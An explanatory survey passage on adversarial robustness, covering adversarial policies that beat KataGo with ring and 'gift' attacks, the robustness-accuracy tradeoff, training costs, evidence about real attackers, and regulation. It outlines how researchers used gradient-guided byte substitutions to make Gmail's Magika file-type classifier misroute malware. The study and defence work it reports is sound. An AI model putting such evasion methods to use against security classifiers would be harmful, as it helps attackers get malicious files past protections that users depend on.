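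Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but makes them less robust if the attacker can access the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, for example through adversarial training. This suggests that longer reasoning works better as an addition to robust training than as a replacement for it.

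### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program then searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

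In Go, the network's estimate works like a classifier that sorts positions into wins and losses. An attacker can't alter a position directly, but she can play towards one that the network misjudges. She can make any legal move, so Go has no perturbation budget either.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network but could not see the weights or compute gradients through them. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo because a program that always loses learns very little.

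When KataGo played without search, the first attacker won 99.9% of its games by tricking it into passing, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a simple rule limiting when KataGo could pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained another attacker against the patched program, and this one found a much deeper weakness.

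This attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, KataGo could save the ring at many points but doesn't detect the danger. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until the move before it loses the ring.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits per move, which would take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

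The attacker loses to human amateurs and beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific blind spot. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

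A comment in the online discussion *Go has been un-solved* suggests that large rings were too rare in KataGo's practice games for the network to learn a general rule about them. Ordinary training likewise does little to correct an image classifier's errors in regions without training images.

### Three defences for Go

Since December 2022, KataGo's developer has started a small share of its practice games, initially 0.08%, from positions in which the attack is under way. By May 2023, the resulting network beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search. But Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, raising its win rate against the new network to 47% at 4,096 visits.

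Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. They hoped Go would be a favourable case because the program was already far better than people, its opponent had few possible moves at each turn, and novices could easily learn to avoid the trap.

One alternative was to train KataGo and the attacker in turn over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The researchers also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the blind spot came from the way convolutional networks combine information from neighbouring points on the board.

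The table shows how often newly trained attackers won. The result at 65,536 visits for the December 2023 network comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work.

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's or transformer's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attack positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
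| Known attack positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

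In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. Training the attacker took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

The nine rounds provided some protection. The final KataGo reliably beat the earlier attackers when it could search, and the separately trained attacker was almost useless against it at 4,096 visits. But the last attacker in the series, which had trained for longer, still won 42% of its games against a much deeper search. That attacker had used 26% as much computation as the defended program.

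The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the main cause. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The transformer was weaker than KataGo, though it reached roughly top human level with 32,768 visits.

Most of the successful attacks still used a ring, varied in ways that people find minor. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that the size of the ring and other features can combine in an enormous number of ways. Each attacker stops searching once it finds a version that works. KataGo learned to handle the versions in its training but did not learn the general rule, which a novice can learn from a short explanation.

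KataGo's great skill therefore did not make it robust. Self-play training made it very good in the positions that its own games tended to reach, but an opponent trying to exploit it could steer towards others. Extra search made the attacks less effective, as longer reasoning did for OpenAI's models, but could not fully make up for a network that misjudged the position. The defences also increased the computation needed for a successful attack, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness. The obstacle is finding those attacks, which in their repeated contest took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

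### Beyond ordinary self-play

Tseng and colleagues also suggested training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of the same program. No newer test of defences for Go appears to have been published, but researchers have tried similar ideas in other games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two population-based methods made fighting-game programs harder to exploit than one trained as a single player. A specially trained opponent still beat every program more than half the time, and people could beat them fairly consistently with simple strategies.

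*GARIP* (2026) changes self-play itself. In ordinary self-play, a program can go in circles, learning a new strategy that beats its current one but loses to one it has forgotten. The method uses a running average as a moving reference point to reduce this. In tests that included Connect Four, Othello and Hex, it made programs harder to exploit where ordinary self-play went in circles. In a game where ordinary self-play did not go in circles, it produced a stronger program than the new method did, and one that was harder to exploit. The researchers have not yet tried the method on programs that combine a network with search, as KataGo does.

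## What does robustness cost, and do deployed systems need it?

Most of the robust image classifiers described so far make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. Most inputs to a deployed system aren't attacks, so even a small loss of accuracy on these inputs can cause more errors than the defence prevents. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

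Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has a label of +1 or −1 and one reliable feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

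With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 typically varies by 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the average more than on the reliable feature.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature so that it looks exactly as if it came from the other class. The accuracy of a classifier that averages the weak features then falls to 0.1%. The attack leaves the reliable feature close to +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

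No combination of the features avoids the problem. In 95% of attacked inputs, the reliable feature points to the right class and the weak ones point to the wrong class, so the classifier has to trust the reliable feature. But the same disagreement occurs in 5% of unaltered inputs, where it is the reliable feature that is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make errors on only 1% of all unaltered inputs, so it can trust the reliable feature in at most a fifth of these cases. It can't tell them apart from attacked inputs, so its robust accuracy is at most 95% × 1/5 = 19%. In general, for a clean error rate δ and a feature that is right with probability p,

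robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p).

At 96% clean accuracy the limit rises to 76%, and at 95% it no longer forces any loss. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the data distribution.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that photographs aren't like this. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one in a different class. In CIFAR-10 the smallest such distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. Photographs of house numbers had the narrowest margin, with a smallest distance of 0.094, about three times the budget, after the researchers set aside three faulty examples.

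They then proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a rule that assigns each input to the nearest class makes no errors and withstands any change smaller than r. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 27/255. The theorem doesn't apply to Tsipras and colleagues' problem, whose classes overlap.

The rule needs the distance to every possible image of a class, but a developer has only a sample. Two photographs are also far apart in ℓ∞ distance if they differ strongly in just one pixel, so even photographs of two different dogs usually are. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on new images. The distances also don't guarantee that a picture changed within the budget keeps its meaning. Bartoldson and colleagues found that changes of 8/255 made some CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable to people.

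So a robust and accurate rule may exist for photographs even if we don't know how to learn it. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods, which produce networks that do much worse on new images than on their training images. One adversarially trained network correctly classified 93% of attacked CIFAR-10 training images but only 44% of attacked test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. On the house numbers, it raised the accuracy of a TRADES network from 54.4% to 62.4% under PGD and from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it barely changed the robustness of networks trained with plain adversarial training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and emphasizes the amount of training data.

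### The accuracy gap in practice

*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, measures how much clean accuracy developers have given up. It compares the clean accuracy of each of the 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings with that of ordinary models. One comparison uses the best ordinary model on a public leaderboard. Another uses an ordinary network of the same design, which comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. For 94 models, no one had published a result for an ordinary network of the exact design, so the study used a related design.

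The table gives averages over all the models in each ranking, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or related design | Gap to same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
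| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 is probably too high. *VanillaBench* reports a gap of 20.21 points for the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which implies 95.34% accuracy for a related ordinary network. It lists that same accuracy for the network on CIFAR-10, and it lists 80.75% for another common design on CIFAR-100, so the study seems to have used the wrong dataset's accuracy for at least some models. The last column avoids substituted designs but covers only ten CIFAR-100 models.

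A gap of about eight points on CIFAR-10 means 12 or 13 errors in every hundred clean images instead of about five. Some of the study's choices understate the gap between robust and ordinary models. About a quarter of the robust models in that ranking trained on extra data, and the ImageNet comparison uses ordinary networks trained with older recipes. But the averages also include many old models, which lowers the clean accuracy reported for robust models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ attack average 93.65% on clean images, two to three points below the 96% that *VanillaBench* lists for a common ordinary design. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, the latest year covered.

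The smaller gap among the best models fits Yang and colleagues' view, because the photographs stayed the same while the training improved. But some gap remains in nearly every matched comparison, as Tsipras and colleagues would expect if photographs contain useful patterns that an attacker can reverse. The measurements therefore show that robustness currently reduces accuracy, but not whether it always will.

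### Uneven losses

Average accuracy can also hide large losses in particular classes. If a class makes up 1% of the test images and its accuracy falls from 90% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that robust training should preserve accuracy in each class.

Accuracy losses can be uneven across classes even when every class has the same number of images. Han Xu and colleagues reported in *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021) that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 93% of clean car images correctly but only 65% of clean cat images. Under PGD attack, those figures fell to 67% and 17%. A buyer who saw only the average accuracy would not know how little protection the network gave cat images.

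*Taming the Long Tail* (2026) analyses a simplified problem in which having some classes rarer than others lowers both clean and robust accuracy, so correcting the imbalance should improve both. The analysis covers only linear classifiers and normally distributed data.

### Computing cost

Each PGD step requires running the network forwards and backwards again, so training time rises with the number of steps. *Ignition Phase* (2025) measured 19 seconds for one ordinary pass through the training data and 124 seconds for an adversarial pass with 20 attack steps. At those speeds, 100 passes would take about 32 minutes with ordinary training and almost three and a half hours with adversarial training. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that generating the attacks took 85% to 99% of the time spent on each batch.

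Several methods reduce the compute needed for adversarial training. *Ignition Phase* starts with 10 to 30 ordinary passes and saves 8% to 25% of the training time. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) concentrates on a selected 20% of the training examples, which cut training on CIFAR-100 from 36.6 to 16.0 minutes. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the attack steps with a single pass that takes more compute, but it still takes less in total than PGD training with three or more steps.

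Better robustness requires far more resources than these figures suggest, because it also takes larger networks and more data. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. They also had difficulty reproducing some of the best published results exactly, which makes more work for anyone who wants to use those methods.

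Once trained, a robust network takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one of the same design. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) makes this point about the methods it compares. Purifiers and randomised smoothing, by contrast, require extra computation for every input.

### Who attacks deployed systems?

Whether these trade-offs are worthwhile depends on how often people attack and what methods they use. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) argues that attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. The paper found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures.

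*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* also uses data from a security company that runs a neural network to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages simply differed from anything in the training data. The paper's website has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. Those the researchers examined closely used tricks that had been known for decades.

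The sample could easily have missed stronger attacks, because it contained only pages close to the decision boundary. If an attacker had used gradients to push a page deep into the harmless region, the detector would have classified it as harmless with high confidence, and no expert would have looked at it. The incident database likewise contains only attacks that someone noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

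A phishing competition in 2021 shows why simple methods appeal to attackers. Teams had to evade a detector whose inner workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. For a criminal, the hours saved may matter more than the extra queries, yet none of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed measured the human effort an attack takes.

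Content moderation systems can also make gradient attacks harder by surrounding the model with other checks. Facebook's spam detection, another of their cases, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block large-scale attempts, such as attacks that send many queries, and only a few events reach the deep learning at the bottom. The verdict is also delayed, so an attacker can't quickly test one small change after another.

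Attackers of network intrusion detectors face similar obstacles. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't normally query these detectors or see their gradients, and that changing one feature of network traffic often forces changes in others. Changes that require no knowledge of the model are easier. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) also concluded that such attacks are impractical, particularly against detectors that keep changing. Even for images, *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) found that existing black-box attacks sacrifice some requirements of a practical attack to meet others.

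### The Gmail case

The best recent evidence on the other side comes from malware detection. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied how Gmail checks attachments. Thorough scanning is too slow to apply to every file, so after a quick check for known malware, a neural network called Magika identifies the file's type and sends it to a specialised scanner. If an attacker can make Magika mistake a malicious PDF for another file type, the PDF goes to a scanner that isn't designed to find its malware.

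Google had released Magika publicly, with the same weights Gmail used, so the researchers could carry out a white-box attack. At each step they used gradients to find promising replacements for individual bytes, tried a batch of them and kept the best. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. In a proof of concept, they also got malware past Gmail's whole detection system, with Google's permission and without sending it to anyone else.

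A gradient attack was easier here than disguising the malware from a scanner built to find it. The number of altered bytes matters less than the number of altered pixels would in a picture, because nobody looks at the bytes and a file with a thousand altered ones can still do its damage. Nasr and colleagues used the byte count mainly to compare defences. Their own defence keeps some details of the deployed model secret. Against it, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Google has since deployed this defence in Gmail.

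The case shows that a company can give outsiders white-box access to a security system without a break-in. These attackers were researchers, so the case isn't evidence that criminals use gradients.

### The case against robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should manage the risk in other ways. They compare the expected cost of errors with and without a robust model. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacked inputs only as often as on clean ones. If all errors cost the same and training is free, the two models break even when

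z = A · p.

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate on clean inputs and attacks make up 1% of all inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

The average CIFAR-10 gap of 7.6 points is much larger than that. With A at 95%, attacks would have to exceed 8% of all inputs before the robust model was more accurate overall. Actual robust models also fail against many attacks within their perturbation budget. At the average robust accuracy of 53.4%, the threshold rises to about 12%.

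The break-even share is lower when a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved in error. An honest customer may return the money, but a fraudster may have moved it abroad. If each successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even share in the CIFAR-10 example falls from 12% to about one input in 700.

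However, Raff and colleagues put the cost of training a robust model at 100 to over 1,000 times that of an ordinary one. This is far above the sixfold increase in *Ignition Phase*, though costs could rise far more than sixfold for a developer who also needs a larger network and much more data.

They then consider which attacks an average company is likely to face. They rate white-box evasion as impractical because someone with that much access usually has easier ways to do harm. For example, a person who can secretly alter a hospital's scans could change the patient's record instead. They rate evasion with partial or no knowledge of the model as realistic, but cite tests in which attacks with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. These ratings are based on the researchers' judgement, not measured attack rates, and the Gmail case is an exception to their view of white-box attacks.

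Their remedies mostly change the system around the model. A company can require a credit card or security key for access, add hand-written rules, or retrain every few months so that attacks go out of date. It can also estimate p by checking a random sample of decisions by hand. If 1,000 checked decisions include no attacks, p is probably below 0.3%. That bound would be enough if all errors were equally serious, but ruling out a rate of one in 700 would take about 2,100 checks, and the checkers must be able to recognise attacks.

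Raff and colleagues describe a case in which criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and issuing them cryptographic keys, which would remove the need to trust face recognition. They also discuss a printed pattern worn on a hat to defeat face recognition. The wearer may attract a guard's attention, and the pattern worked much less well on other recognition models.

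Raff and colleagues still see a use for robust models in some cases. The antivirus company Cylance sold its detector to home users, so anyone could take it apart and learn which strings of text made a malicious file look harmless. Access controls could not solve that problem, and robust machine learning was one of the few remedies available. The researchers also recommend considering robust models for governments, banks, suppliers whose models other companies build on, and companies that have already had a data breach.

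### When outside controls are missing

The strongest reply is that many of these controls require time, a known user or a person who can intervene. Facebook can delay a verdict on a post, but a car has to react to a road sign at once and can't identify whoever put a sticker on it. The sign memory that may have protected some commercial cars from stickers is also a control outside the classifier. A system that acts without human review and has no such check depends much more on the model's own margins.

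Attacks are also becoming easier to attempt. Dreadnode, a security company, documents ready-made versions of HopSkipJump, the Boundary Attack and Square Attack, along with tools that change a text classifier's answer by swapping words or adding typing errors. People can run these without working out the mathematics. Language-model agents had broken some published defences by early 2025, and models have become much better at programming since. Break-even calculations based on 2022 attack rates may therefore go out of date quickly.

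Raff and colleagues accept much of this. They expect adversarial attacks eventually to become the easiest way into a system if companies improve only their conventional security, and they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. The disagreement is largely about which systems need robustness now.

### What official bodies ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), updated in 2025. NIST identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against evasion that have held up, but warns that the first two reduce accuracy and that verification needs heavy computation. It also calls for testing against strong adaptive attacks, though it does not set a minimum robust accuracy.

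Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is binding, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act uses "robustness" mainly to mean resistance to errors and faults. It covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, where it requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate".

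The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postpones them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Neither text specifies a perturbation budget or a required test. A convincing case would probably start with a threat model for the actual use, then test the whole system, including any filters and access controls, against adaptive attacks. It would compare clean accuracy with that of an ordinary model and report results for each class. A certificate or a high RobustBench score would be evidence of robustness only to the kind of input change it covers.

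A company could also argue, in line with Raff and colleagues, that controls outside the model are an appropriate measure and that it doesn't need a robust model. Article 15 allows this argument because it requires measures against attacks without prescribing how the model must be trained. It does not specify how much protection is enough when the system acts without human review. The Act leaves much of this detail to technical standards, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers.
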